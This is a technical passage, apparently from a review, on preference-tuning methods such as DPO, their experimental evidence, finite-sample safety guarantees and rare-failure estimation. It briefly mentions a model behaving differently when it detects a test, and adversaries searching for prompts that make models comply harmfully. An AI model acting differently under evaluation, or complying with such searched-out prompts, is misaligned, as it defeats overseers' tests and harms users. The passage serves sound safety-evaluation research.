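In this test, VRPO did better than DPO, even when its auxiliary preference model came from DPO's estimated rewards. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory because the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, Ye and colleagues' theorem gives VRPO no large-sample advantage over DPO if the reward model is also correct. They suspect that DPO had learned the preferences poorly, because its fitted probabilities differed substantially from the true ones. If so, DPO was still far from its large-sample limit, even on a problem that suited its assumptions.

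### When the preference curve is wrong

Kallus simulated annotators whose choices do not follow the logistic curve that DPO assumes. Each simulated prompt is a list of 20 random numbers with the same ten possible responses, and the reference policy chooses among them uniformly. A randomly generated neural network plays the part of the best policy and determines the rewards. If one response's reward is higher by u, the chance of preferring it is

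½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)).

At s = 0 this is a logistic curve. At larger s, the labels look as if half the annotators added s to the reward of one response and half added it to the reward of the other. With s = 1.5, the higher-reward response wins 56% of comparisons when the reward gap is 1 and 94% when it is 2. DPO can't fit both figures, because in DPO's model doubling the gap doubles the log-odds.

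Kallus gave each method 1,000 labelled pairs, repeated the experiment 1,000 times, and compared average rewards at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. All the methods did well at s = 0. DPO got worse as s grew. OSPO, which estimates the curve by regression, had the highest reward at every s. PSPO, which fits the best increasing curve, was almost unaffected by s but had lower rewards overall, which Kallus attributes to its rough loss surface. RSPO, the ranking method, handled small values of s but got worse at larger ones, because its practical version uses a logistic loss.

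The simulation confirms that a wrong curve can harm DPO and that estimating the curve can repair the damage. But every run used 1,000 pairs to train a network with 2,058 weights, so the simulation does not test convergence. The setup also made the task easier for the methods, because the learner had the same architecture as the network that defined the best policy.

### A thousand times more data

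Pukdee and colleagues vary the amount of training data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons. Their 16 items serve as both prompts and responses. A two-layer network assigns each pair of items a true score between −1 and 1, and a second network of the same design learns the scores from labels. In one version, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, they alter the preferences so that the model no longer fits them exactly, but the closest Bradley–Terry scores stay the same. The learned scores should therefore converge to the same values in both versions.

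The table gives the root mean squared error of the learned scores and the average error of the predicted preferences in percentage points, over five random seeds.

| Comparisons | Score error, model holds | Score error, model fails | Preference error, model holds | Preference error, model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
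| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

When the Bradley–Terry model fails, the scores still approach their target, but the predicted preferences remain 6.6 points off on average. Most of that gap would remain even if the scores matched their target exactly. These results support the theorem on misspecified models.

However, the errors fall very slowly. When the model holds, going from 128 to 32,768 comparisons (256 times the data) reduces the score error by a factor of 2.4, while the root-n rate would reduce it by a factor of 16. The observed rate is about n^(−0.16), so halving the error takes roughly 85 times the data. Pukdee and colleagues' error bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), or by a factor of 4 over the same range. The slower fall in the actual error doesn't contradict the bound, because an upper bound can start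 far above the actual error.

Part of the explanation is that the network's error starts low. If each prompt–response pair had its own freely adjustable score, maximum likelihood would have a typical error of about 22/√n, which is 1.9 at 128 comparisons. The network's error is only 0.24 with the same number of comparisons because its scores must stay between −1 and 1, so there is much less error for more data to remove. At 32,768 comparisons the errors are similar, 0.12 for the free scores and 0.10 for the network.

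That doesn't explain the last row. With 131,072 comparisons, the free scores would have an error of about 0.06, while the network's error is 0.098 when the model holds. The true scores come from a network of the same design, so an exact maximum-likelihood fit should do at least as well as the free scores. The remaining error probably comes from training. Pukdee and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data and chose among three learning rates using 2,048 validation comparisons. That is too few to distinguish good fits reliably, because the expected difference in validation loss between a perfect fit and one with an error of 0.1 is only about 1.6 standard errors. There is also some noise in the averages because they come from five seeds.

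The root-n rate applies to an exact minimiser once the sample is large enough. In this experiment, the small samples were too small for it to apply, and with the large samples, training probably did not reach the minimum. Both problems seem more likely for a language model, which has far more parameters and is usually trained for only a few passes over its preference data.

The source of the comparisons also matters. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, labelled by another reward model. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback, 78.4% on SHP, 74.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 74.0% on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH). Pukdee and colleagues link the differences partly to the size of the reward gaps and partly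 to "connectivity", a measure of how well the training comparisons determine reward differences between test responses. The two safety-focused datasets, HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest connectivity to these general-purpose test pairs.

### Invented preferences for a real language model

Kallus repeated the curve experiment with Qwen3-0.6B. The model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a separate reward model scored them. Kallus then used the same family of curves to turn the score differences into labels. Because the scores define the reward, Kallus could measure each tuned model's performance on its true objective.

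The methods performed similarly when the curve was logistic. As it moved further from logistic, DPO deteriorated more than the three alternatives. OSPO, the clear winner in the simulation, gave noisy results here, and RSPO was the most stable. As in the simulation, RSPO was tested in its practical version with a logistic loss, which Kallus's theorem does not cover.

Kallus recommends reading these results qualitatively. They average four runs, and each evaluation uses 64 prompts from the set that supplied the training data. Training lasted 100 batches of four comparisons, so each policy took gradient steps on at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. A theorem about the exact optimum on all 5,000 has little bearing on a policy trained this briefly.

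### Summaries and conversations

Xu and colleagues tuned language models with their doubly robust method, DRPO, on two datasets of human preferences. They used a Pythia model with one billion parameters for TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, and Qwen2.5-1.5B for HH, which contains conversations with an AI assistant. GPT-4o-mini compared the responses, which were presented in random order.

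On TL;DR, DRPO substantially outperformed PPO and DPO. It also beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. These win rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 test prompts. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate against ORPO runs from about 51% to 64%.

DRPO's margin over IPO is suspiciously large. Xu and colleagues point out that the two methods maximise the same quantity in the population, so the choice of target cannot explain the gap. They argue that the reference policy on TL;DR is wrong, which would hurt IPO more than DRPO. But they ran DPO and most of its variants with default settings, and a poorly tuned baseline could lose by as much.

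On HH, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and roughly tied with DPO. With a more general preference model, it did better than both. Xu and colleagues also tested this second version on the broader instructions of AlpacaEval 2, where it performed about as well as three DPO variants designed for noisy labels. They had first compared every tuned model with GPT-4-Turbo, but all of the tuned models did so badly that they compared them with the model before preference tuning instead.

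None of these comparisons isolates the doubly robust correction. DRPO also generates new responses during training and scores them with a separate preference model, which DPO does not do. PPO does both, so the 57% result against PPO probably comes closest to testing the correction, although the two methods also optimise their objectives differently.

Ye and colleagues report larger gains for VRPO on HH. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, VRPO beat DPO in 78–81% of comparisons and the model before preference tuning in 92–95%, across five sampling temperatures, which control how random the responses are. The gains on TL;DR were modest. They suggest that the reference policy was wrong there, because its developers had trained it only on preferred summaries. VRPO's main guarantees assume that the reference policy is known.

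On HH, VRPO used a hinge loss because the usual logistic loss made the gradients explode. DPO with a hinge loss won only 40–46% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, so the change of loss does not explain VRPO's advantage. Ye and colleagues attribute it to lower variance. If they are right, the advantage should disappear as data accumulate, with each method eventually winning half the time, because VRPO and DPO estimate the same parameters when they use the same loss and a correct reference policy. VRPO won 81–84% of comparisons with the hinge version of DPO, but a result at one sample size cannot show whether that gap would close. Measuring the variance would require retraining with both methods on many resampled datasets and comparing how much each method's policies vary.

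### Correcting simulated AI labels

Xia and colleagues tested their two methods for combining many AI labels with a few human ones. In most experiments they made the AI labels by flipping 40% of the true labels at random, and then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. The table compares debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on this mixture and with DPO trained on only true labels. The opponent is the untuned model for film reviews and the dataset's own responses for the other tasks.

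| Task and sampling temperature | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, 0.1 | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, 1.0 | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Dialogue, 0.1 | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, 0.7 | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |

Debiased DPO recovers most of the lost performance, and in two rows it slightly outperforms DPO trained with every label correct. This is unlikely to be a real advantage, since debiased DPO has strictly less information. Differences of a point or two probably reflect noise in training and evaluation.

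Random flips are a mild form of bias. If annotators prefer one response with probability g, the flipped labels mark it as preferred with probability 0.4 + 0.2g, which is above one half whenever g is. The flips therefore weaken every preference without reversing any. An AI judge biased toward long answers would reverse many preferences, and those reversals are the main reason to correct its labels.

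More importantly, the table doesn't include DPO trained only on the restored human labels, so it doesn't show whether the AI labels helped at all. With 40% random flips, the correlation between AI and human labels is about 0.2 when both are evenly balanced. Even the best correction could then reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a single win rate by only about 4%, and the simple difference that debiased DPO uses would give a noisier estimate than the human labels alone. This theory for a win rate may not carry over exactly to training a policy.

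Xia and colleagues also ran a more realistic dialogue test. Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels, and the larger Qwen3-30B stood in for the human annotators and judged the results. The two models' labels matched on 62% of pairs. At temperature 0.1, debiased DPO scored 79.1%, compared with 72.3% for DPO on mixed labels and 83.7% for DPO on the larger model's labels.

Their second method, DIPO, estimates the win rate directly and comes with an efficiency theorem. It beat the uncorrected version, IPO, in every test, but it did not always beat Sampled IPO, an offline variant without the correction. Sampled IPO scored 73.1% to DIPO's 71.7% on summaries at temperature 0.1, and 74.6% to DIPO's 67.8% at temperature 1.0 in a test with two language models as annotators.

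Adding a second win-rate estimate, based only on human labels, improved DIPO in every experiment. This is surprising if DIPO is already efficient, and it suggests that the conditions of the efficiency theorem, which require the judge's errors to vanish, did not hold. Part of the gain may also come from a weaker KL penalty. Adding two estimates of the same win rate roughly doubles the win-rate term in the objective, so the penalty has about half its previous relative weight unless the developer also doubles β.

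### What a language model's verdict measures

Most of the comparisons on summaries and dialogue use a language model as the judge, so they estimate how often that model prefers one policy to another. That is a different target from the human preferences such a method is meant to recover. The choice of judge can also seem arbitrary. In Xia and colleagues' dialogue test, Qwen3-1.7B was the weak annotator whose errors needed correcting, and Qwen3-30B was the substitute for human annotators. In their main DIPO experiments on summaries and dialogue, Qwen3-30B produced the biased labels, while Qwen3-1.7B provided the "human" labels and judged the final responses.

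The judge's instructions also affect the target. For TL;DR, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to prefer the shorter summary if it was still clear. This counteracts the known bias towards long answers, but it also rewards brevity for its own sake. For HH, they asked which response was "more helpful" and did not mention harm, so a policy could raise its win rate by answering dangerous requests more fully.

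A win is also weak evidence that a response is accurate. One of Xu and colleagues' examples is a post about students who spent two weeks looking for a younger pupil because they admired his name. In DRPO's summary, they terrified him for four weeks and he was "devastated", neither of which is in the post. GPT-4o-mini preferred this summary to DPO's because it "clearly conveys the main concern". The verdict is reasonable, since DPO's summary was barely coherent and had the search lasting about four years, but it counts as a full win for DRPO despite the invented details.

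Human judges would fix only some of these problems. The fine-tuning results measure average quality at one training-set size, usually against a baseline policy rather than the best one. They suggest that several of the new methods work better than DPO on small models. The largest policy that any of the four groups tuned with its own method has 1.5 billion parameters. The results do not show that any method's error goes to zero, and the experiments were not designed to find rare, serious failures. The experiments with known answers are better evidence for the theory. They confirm that a correct nuisance model can compensate for a wrong one and that an estimated curve can replace a wrong one, but mostly in small problems where the experimenters had made many of the other assumptions true.

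### How to test consistency on a language model

An experimenter could extend Kallus's simulation to full-length text. The first step is to fine-tune a copy of the reference policy in any convenient way and call the result the teacher, π_T. The reward is then defined as

r(x, y) = β log[π_T(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives π_ref · exp(r/β) = π_T, so the teacher is exactly the optimal KL-penalised policy. The experimenter therefore knows the right answer for texts of any length, and the policy class contains it. Labels cost almost nothing, because the experimenter can generate them from the rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula.

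The experimenter would then tune the reference policy on, say, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and so on up to a million comparisons, with several fresh datasets at each size. The KL divergence of the teacher from the tuned policy is easy to estimate by sampling texts from the teacher and averaging the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the tuned policy's. At the root-n rate, this divergence should fall by a factor of four whenever the data increase fourfold. A consistent method's error could fall more slowly, but it should keep falling as the data increase.

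If the error levels off, comparing the tuned policy's training loss with the teacher's can help to explain why. An exact minimiser's loss must be at least as low as the teacher's, so if the tuned policy's loss is higher, the optimiser stopped too early, and more data alone may not help. Repeating the experiment with teachers further from the reference policy would show how quickly convergence slows as coverage worsens.

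Testing robustness requires breaking one assumption at a time by a known amount. For the doubly robust estimator, the experimenter could use a preference model that favours long answers, keep the exact reference policy, and raise the cap on the probability ratios as the sample grows. The estimated win rate should approach the true win rate, and if the cap rises fast enough, 95% intervals should contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

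Real human preferences have no teacher to compare a policy against, so developers can only run a weaker check. They can tune two policies on separate halves of a dataset and measure whether the policies become more alike as the halves grow. If they don't, the method is not converging at those sample sizes. Even if they do, they may be converging to the wrong policy, because both halves contain the same annotators' mistakes.

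## Finite-sample guarantees, safety tests and rare failures

A developer deciding whether to release a model has a fixed number of comparisons. Consistency alone guarantees nothing about the result from that many comparisons, since even the opening section's rule, which reports a win rate of 1 until it has a billion labels, is consistent. A tuning method could likewise be changed to return a model that insults every user whenever the method has fewer than a billion comparisons, without losing its consistency, convergence rate or efficiency.

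Adding a convergence rate doesn't help if the theorem leaves out the constant. The error of an estimated win rate is at most 1, which is below 32,000/√n for any number of labels n up to a billion, so the billion-label rule has an error of order 1/√n with a constant of about 32,000. A sensible method probably has a much smaller constant, but the rate alone doesn't establish that.

### Pointwise and uniform convergence

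The amount of data a method needs can also depend on the truth it estimates. Convergence is pointwise if, for each possible truth P, there is a sample size N(P) beyond which the error is small. It is uniform if a single N works for every P. A developer doesn't know P, so they can't use a pointwise guarantee to tell whether 10,000 labels are enough.

Hodges' estimator shows the difference. It returns 0.5 whenever the share of wins is within n^(−1/4) of 0.5, where n is the sample size, and otherwise returns the share of wins. At any fixed win rate, its limiting variance is no larger than that of the share of wins. But the closer the true win rate is to 0.5 without equaling it, the larger the sample must be before the limit is a good approximation.

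| True win rate | Labels needed before the rule usually stops returning 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10,000 |
| 0.55 | 160,000 |
| 0.51 | 100 million |
| 0.501 | 1 trillion |

At every sample size, the rule does badly for some win rates. With 10,000 labels and a true win rate of 0.59, it returns 0.5 about 98% of the time, an error of 0.09, or 18 standard errors. With 100 million labels, the worst error shrinks to about 0.01, but that is 200 standard errors. The estimate therefore converges uniformly, but the normal approximation behind its confidence interval does not. Regular estimators avoid this particular failure by definition.

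### Averages that no sample can bound

For some quantities, no method has a useful uniform guarantee. Suppose a developer wants a confidence interval for the average harm per response, and harm has no upper limit. Take any distribution of harm and change it so that one response in 100 million does 100 million extra units of harm. The average rises by 1, but a sample of 10,000 responses has a 99.99% chance of containing none of the changed ones. A rarer and larger harm can raise the average by any amount and is even less likely to appear in the sample. An interval that is valid for every distribution must therefore allow for an arbitrarily high average.

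Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that without restrictions on the distribution, a test of whether a mean equals some value can't both keep its false-alarm rate at 5% and detect any other mean more than 5% of the time. This holds at every sample size.

The usual large-sample confidence interval for average harm can miss rare failures. If harm is zero on all but one response in 100,000, a sample of 4,000 responses contains no harm 96% of the time. The sample mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the interval is the single point zero, however bad the rare response is. The central limit theorem does apply to this distribution, but the normal approximation is accurate only for much larger samples.

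A known limit on the value of each observation removes the obstacle, as Romano and Wolf (2000) discuss in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*. A comparison is either a win or a loss, so Chebyshev's inequality could give a valid interval for a win rate at 1,000 labels. Rewards and costs from a neural network have no such limit unless the developer imposes one.

### Bounds with constants that nobody can compute

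The table orders four kinds of guarantee from weakest to strongest, by what they tell a developer with 10,000 labels.

| Guarantee | What the developer learns |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Nothing about the error at 10,000 labels |
| Rate with unknown constants | How fast the error should eventually fall, but not its size |
| Explicit bound | The largest likely error, before training, if every constant is known |
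| Held-out test | A limit on the finished policy's average score, on one measure and one distribution of prompts |

Many theorems on preference tuning give more than a rate but less than an explicit bound. They are called "non-asymptotic" because their inequalities hold at every sample size n, but these contain quantities that the developer cannot calculate.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats alignment as the task of learning a distribution. It assumes that an ideal language model π* exists and that annotators prefer response a to response b with probability

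π*(a | x)^γ / [π*(a | x)^γ + π*(b | x)^γ],

where γ determines how strongly preferences follow the ideal model's probabilities. Maximum likelihood under this assumption gives a policy π̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average KL divergence of π* from π̂ is at most

K · (C/γ²) · ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, which must contain π*. The coverage coefficient C compares a policy's errors on responses from π* with its errors on the responses in the data. A developer can't compute C without knowing π*.

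The appendix gives the full formula for K, which the theorem's statement omits. K depends on R, the most that any response's log-probability can differ from the average for its prompt, and for γ = 0.5 it grows roughly like e^(10R). With R = 1, C = 1 and 1,000 candidate policies, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 16 million comparisons. With R = 10, it takes about 10^46. Even R = 10 is small for long texts, since a 200-token response reaches it if each token is 5% more likely than average. The paper lists reducing this exponential dependence as future work.

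*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) studies why DPO's responses can get worse while its training loss improves. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a policy on each part with a cautious version of DPO. It then combines the L policies by giving each response the lowest probability that any of them gives it, up to rescaling. A response that one policy favours because of a few lucky labels loses its advantage unless the other policies also favour it.

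Their Theorem 3.3 compares PEPO with any policy π* that the developer might have wanted. The shortfall in KL-penalised reward is at most of order

√( C* · e^(R_max) · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N ),

where N is the number of comparisons, R_max is the largest possible reward, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of possible prompts and responses. C* is the average ratio of π*'s probabilities to those of the policy that produced the data, with the average taken under π*. The main improvement over DPO is that C* involves only one policy. If the data contain a good response a quarter of the time and a bad one once in a million, C* is 4 for the policy that always gives the good response. The corresponding coefficient for DPO covers every policy, including the one that always gives the bad response, so it is at least a million.

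PEPO runs without knowledge of C*, but the developer needs C* to compute the bound. Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that the factor e^(R_max) is unavoidable when the dataset is fixed. With ten prompts, ten possible responses to each, R_max = 5, C* = 2 and all hidden factors equal to one, guaranteeing a shortfall of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 90 million comparisons. The theorem also treats each prompt separately, so nothing the policies learn from one prompt carries over to another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 responses of 200 tokens, which makes the bound meaningless for real text.

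The same theorem gives a formula for the number of parts, L, which is 35 for the small example and more than 15,000 for 200-token responses. In experiments on language models, two or three parts were enough, and on two of the models further splitting made the results worse because each policy had less data.

### HC-RLHF and the held-out safety test

Measuring the finished policy on fresh data avoids most of these constants. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a training method, HC-RLHF, around such a test. It has five steps:

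1. Annotators compare responses separately for helpfulness and for harmfulness. The developer fits a reward model to the helpfulness labels and a cost model to the harmfulness labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula for each.
2. The developer divides the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
3. Training maximises the reward, with a KL penalty, while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin below a threshold τ.
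4. The trained policy answers the m prompts in the safety set. The cost model scores the answers, and the developer computes an upper confidence limit, the mean cost plus t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t distribution.
5. If the upper limit is at or below τ, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the previous model.

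The margin in training makes the constraint pessimistic to allow for noise in each batch and repeated checks on the same prompts. At the 90% level, with batches of 64, a safety set of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 3, the average cost in training has to be about 2 below the threshold.

The safety test itself needs a much smaller margin. If the mean cost on 4,000 safety prompts is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 3, the 90% upper limit is −0.04, so the policy passes at τ = 0. With the same mean and standard deviation on 1,000 prompts, the upper limit is 0.02, so the method returns no model.

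By Theorem 4.2, the probability of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. An unsafe policy can pass only if the upper limit falls below its true average cost, and by construction this happens with probability at most δ. The bound holds regardless of how well training worked, how large the network is or whether the reward model is correct.

The guarantee applies across all runs of the procedure, including those that return no model. If every candidate is slightly unsafe, up to 10% of them can still pass the safety test when δ = 0.1, and every model the method returns is then unsafe. A developer who keeps retraining after each failure weakens the guarantee further. With ten unsafe candidates, each tested on a fresh safety set, the chance that at least one passes is up to about 65%.

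The t-test also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues justify this by the central limit theorem, but the normal approximation can fail when high costs are very rare, as in the sample of 4,000 harmless responses above. In their appendix, they offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative for costs with known limits. For costs between −10 and 10 and 4,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.34, compared with 0.06 for the t-test in the example.

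### What the safety test measures

HC-RLHF's guarantee concerns the average cost under a learned cost model, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 1% of responses have a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.49, and the policy passes the safety test at τ = 0 given enough prompts. In the experiments, the cost model still rated 1–3% of HC-RLHF's responses as harmful.

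Fresh prompts do not protect a safety test against errors in the cost model. Training tends to favour responses whose harm the cost model underestimates, and the same model then scores the test. Having people judge the responses in the safety set would address this problem.

The threshold is also hard to interpret. As with rewards, comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost could turn a pass into a failure without changing the fit to the labels. The earlier Safe RLHF method used extra loss terms to push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning until someone calibrates it against responses of known harmfulness.

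None of the 30 runs that tested the guarantee with Qwen2-1.5B at δ = 0.1 returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that the guarantee allows. But the runs resampled the same data, so they weren't independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that pessimistic training worked but not whether the test can catch an unsafe policy.

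In a second experiment, with Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers tested five thresholds, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest, in a single run each. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30, and HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with the rest tied. Chance alone would produce a harmlessness gap this large about one time in twenty.

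A safety test at the end of training does not cover the policies that annotators see along the way. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim to keep all of those policies within the harm limits, with high probability. Their method asks evaluators whether single responses are acceptable, which gives the threshold a clear meaning, and takes smaller steps as the policy approaches a limit. The limits still apply to averages. The method needs about ε^(−8) + d⁵ε^(−7) human judgments to come within ε of the best safe policy, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of parameters. The researchers describe the leading term as independent of d, which is true as ε goes to zero. For a billion parameters, though, the d⁵ term is larger unless ε is below 10^(−45), and at ε = 0.1 it equals 10^52.

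### The arithmetic of rare harm

An average score is a very inefficient way to look for a rare failure, because the failure barely changes the average. A failure on 1 in 100,000 prompts changes a win rate by at most 0.00001. A developer would need 10 billion labels for that change to equal two standard errors at a win rate near one half.

Testing for the failure directly takes about 33,000 times fewer observations than using the win rate, because preference labels vary on almost every prompt, while the failure test almost always gives the same result. It also gives a finite-sample guarantee with no unknown constants. If the failure rate is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. At p = 1/100,000, this falls to 5% at about 300,000 trials, so a developer who sees no failures in 300,000 independent trials can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

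To have a good chance of passing, the model must have a true failure rate far below the limit. If the rate is 1 in 300,000, the model has only a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. For a 95% chance, the rate must be about 1 in 6 million.

The test also depends on the judge recognising failures. If it misses half of them, 300,000 clean verdicts support a limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 50,000. False alarms are easier to handle because people can check them by hand. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses would produce about 300 flags in 300,000 responses.

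Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is acceptable depends on how heavily the model is used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, that rate produces 10,000 failures daily. Keeping the expected number below one a day requires a failure rate below one in a billion, and confirming that rate takes about 3 billion trials without a failure.

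### Estimating failures too rare to see

When a failure is much rarer than 1/n, a sample of n almost always contains none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a sample cannot distinguish a probability of 10^(−10) from one of 10^(−20). Researchers have since developed ways to estimate rare probabilities without waiting for the event to happen.

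Some failures are rare because a model only occasionally answers a given prompt badly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples, it did so at least once for 74%. Part of that increase could come from the automated judge, because a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 10,000.

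To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They sample from this unsafe version and reweight the harmful answers by probability ratios, as in the doubly robust win-rate estimator, but here they can design the sampling policy to cover the rare answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10^(−4). At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answers 95% of the time.

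Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by retraining a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They tested this method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as 10^(−9). For one family of events with probabilities below 10^(−7), the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included in the comparison. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

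The main danger is that the unsafe copy may rarely produce some kinds of failure. If half of the harmful answers are in English and half in code, and the copy has learned to produce only the English ones, a typical estimate will be half the true probability. The estimator is still unbiased if the copy gives the coded answers some tiny probability, because one will very occasionally appear with an enormous weight, but until then the sample contains no sign of the error.

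Other methods need no unsafe copy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers a method that breaks a rare probability into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of cases reach the first level of a risk score, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on for five levels, the final probability is 1 in 100,000, but each step only requires estimating a probability of 1 in 10.

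Failures can also be rare because few prompts cause them. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p of a bad answer for each prompt in a small test set, then extrapolate to the worst prompt in a larger one. They fit a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts, relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10^(−6) and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10^(−4). Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further factor of ten, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will produce a bad answer 1.7% of the time.

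The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the prompts. Extreme-value theory justifies the straight line only in the limit, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where it applies. The forecast is therefore useful evidence about risk, but not a finite-sample guarantee.

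### Users who choose their prompts

A run of 300,000 trials without a failure puts an upper bound on how often the model fails on prompts drawn from the test distribution, but it does not show that no failing prompt exists. If one kind of prompt makes up 1 in 500,000 of the test distribution and always causes a failure, the run has a 55% chance of missing it. An ordinary user will almost never send such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can publish it and cause a failure every time they send it.

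If no prompt becomes more than 100 times as common in deployment as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of 100, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. No such limit applies when someone searches for a failing prompt and repeats it. Jones and colleagues' extrapolation has the same weakness, because it assumes that test and deployment prompts come from one distribution and covers misuse only by adversaries who don't adapt to the model's answers. Their "worst-query risk" is the highest risk among randomly drawn prompts, not among all the prompts a determined person could write. A guarantee based on testing also fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

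Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request, even ones not meant as attacks, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their guarantee may weaken if users rephrase requests to evade detection or if once-rare harmful prompts become common.

A worst-case guarantee would cover every prompt, which sampling cannot do for open-ended text. Developers can still learn more by testing many categories separately than by measuring one overall average. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in 1,000 categories all at once, they need about 1,000 trials per category with no failures, or a million in total. A million failure-free trials drawn from ordinary use would show with the same confidence that the overall rate is below about 3 in a million, but could miss a category that people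 rarely ask about. Separate tests would catch a category in which the model always fails, however rare it is, if developers thought to include it.

### Theory as a guide to choosing a method

A defender of large-sample theory can reply that it is meant to show which assumptions matter and which methods are worth trying, not to certify a particular model. The theory can serve that purpose even when its constants are useless.

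*Beyond RLHF* supports this view. In its bound for a method similar to reinforcement learning from human feedback, poor coverage magnifies only the error in learning the reward model, whereas in its bound for a method similar to DPO, it magnifies the error in learning the whole policy. The theory therefore favours the reward-model method if reward models are simpler to learn than policies. On Reddit summaries with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the reward-model method had a win rate of 84% against human-written summaries, compared with 59% for the DPO-like method. However, it also trained for about two and a half days on four GPUs, compared with six hours for the DPO-like method, so extra computation may explain some of the difference.

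PEPO's results match its theory more closely. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with χ²PO, whose guarantee requires knowing the policy that generated the data. On a dataset where that policy was unknown, PEPO won 76% of comparisons with the initial Llama model, and χ²PO won 71%. The gap narrowed in a synthetic test where the reference policy had generated the data, so χ²PO's assumption held.

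## Observations of current models outside their training data

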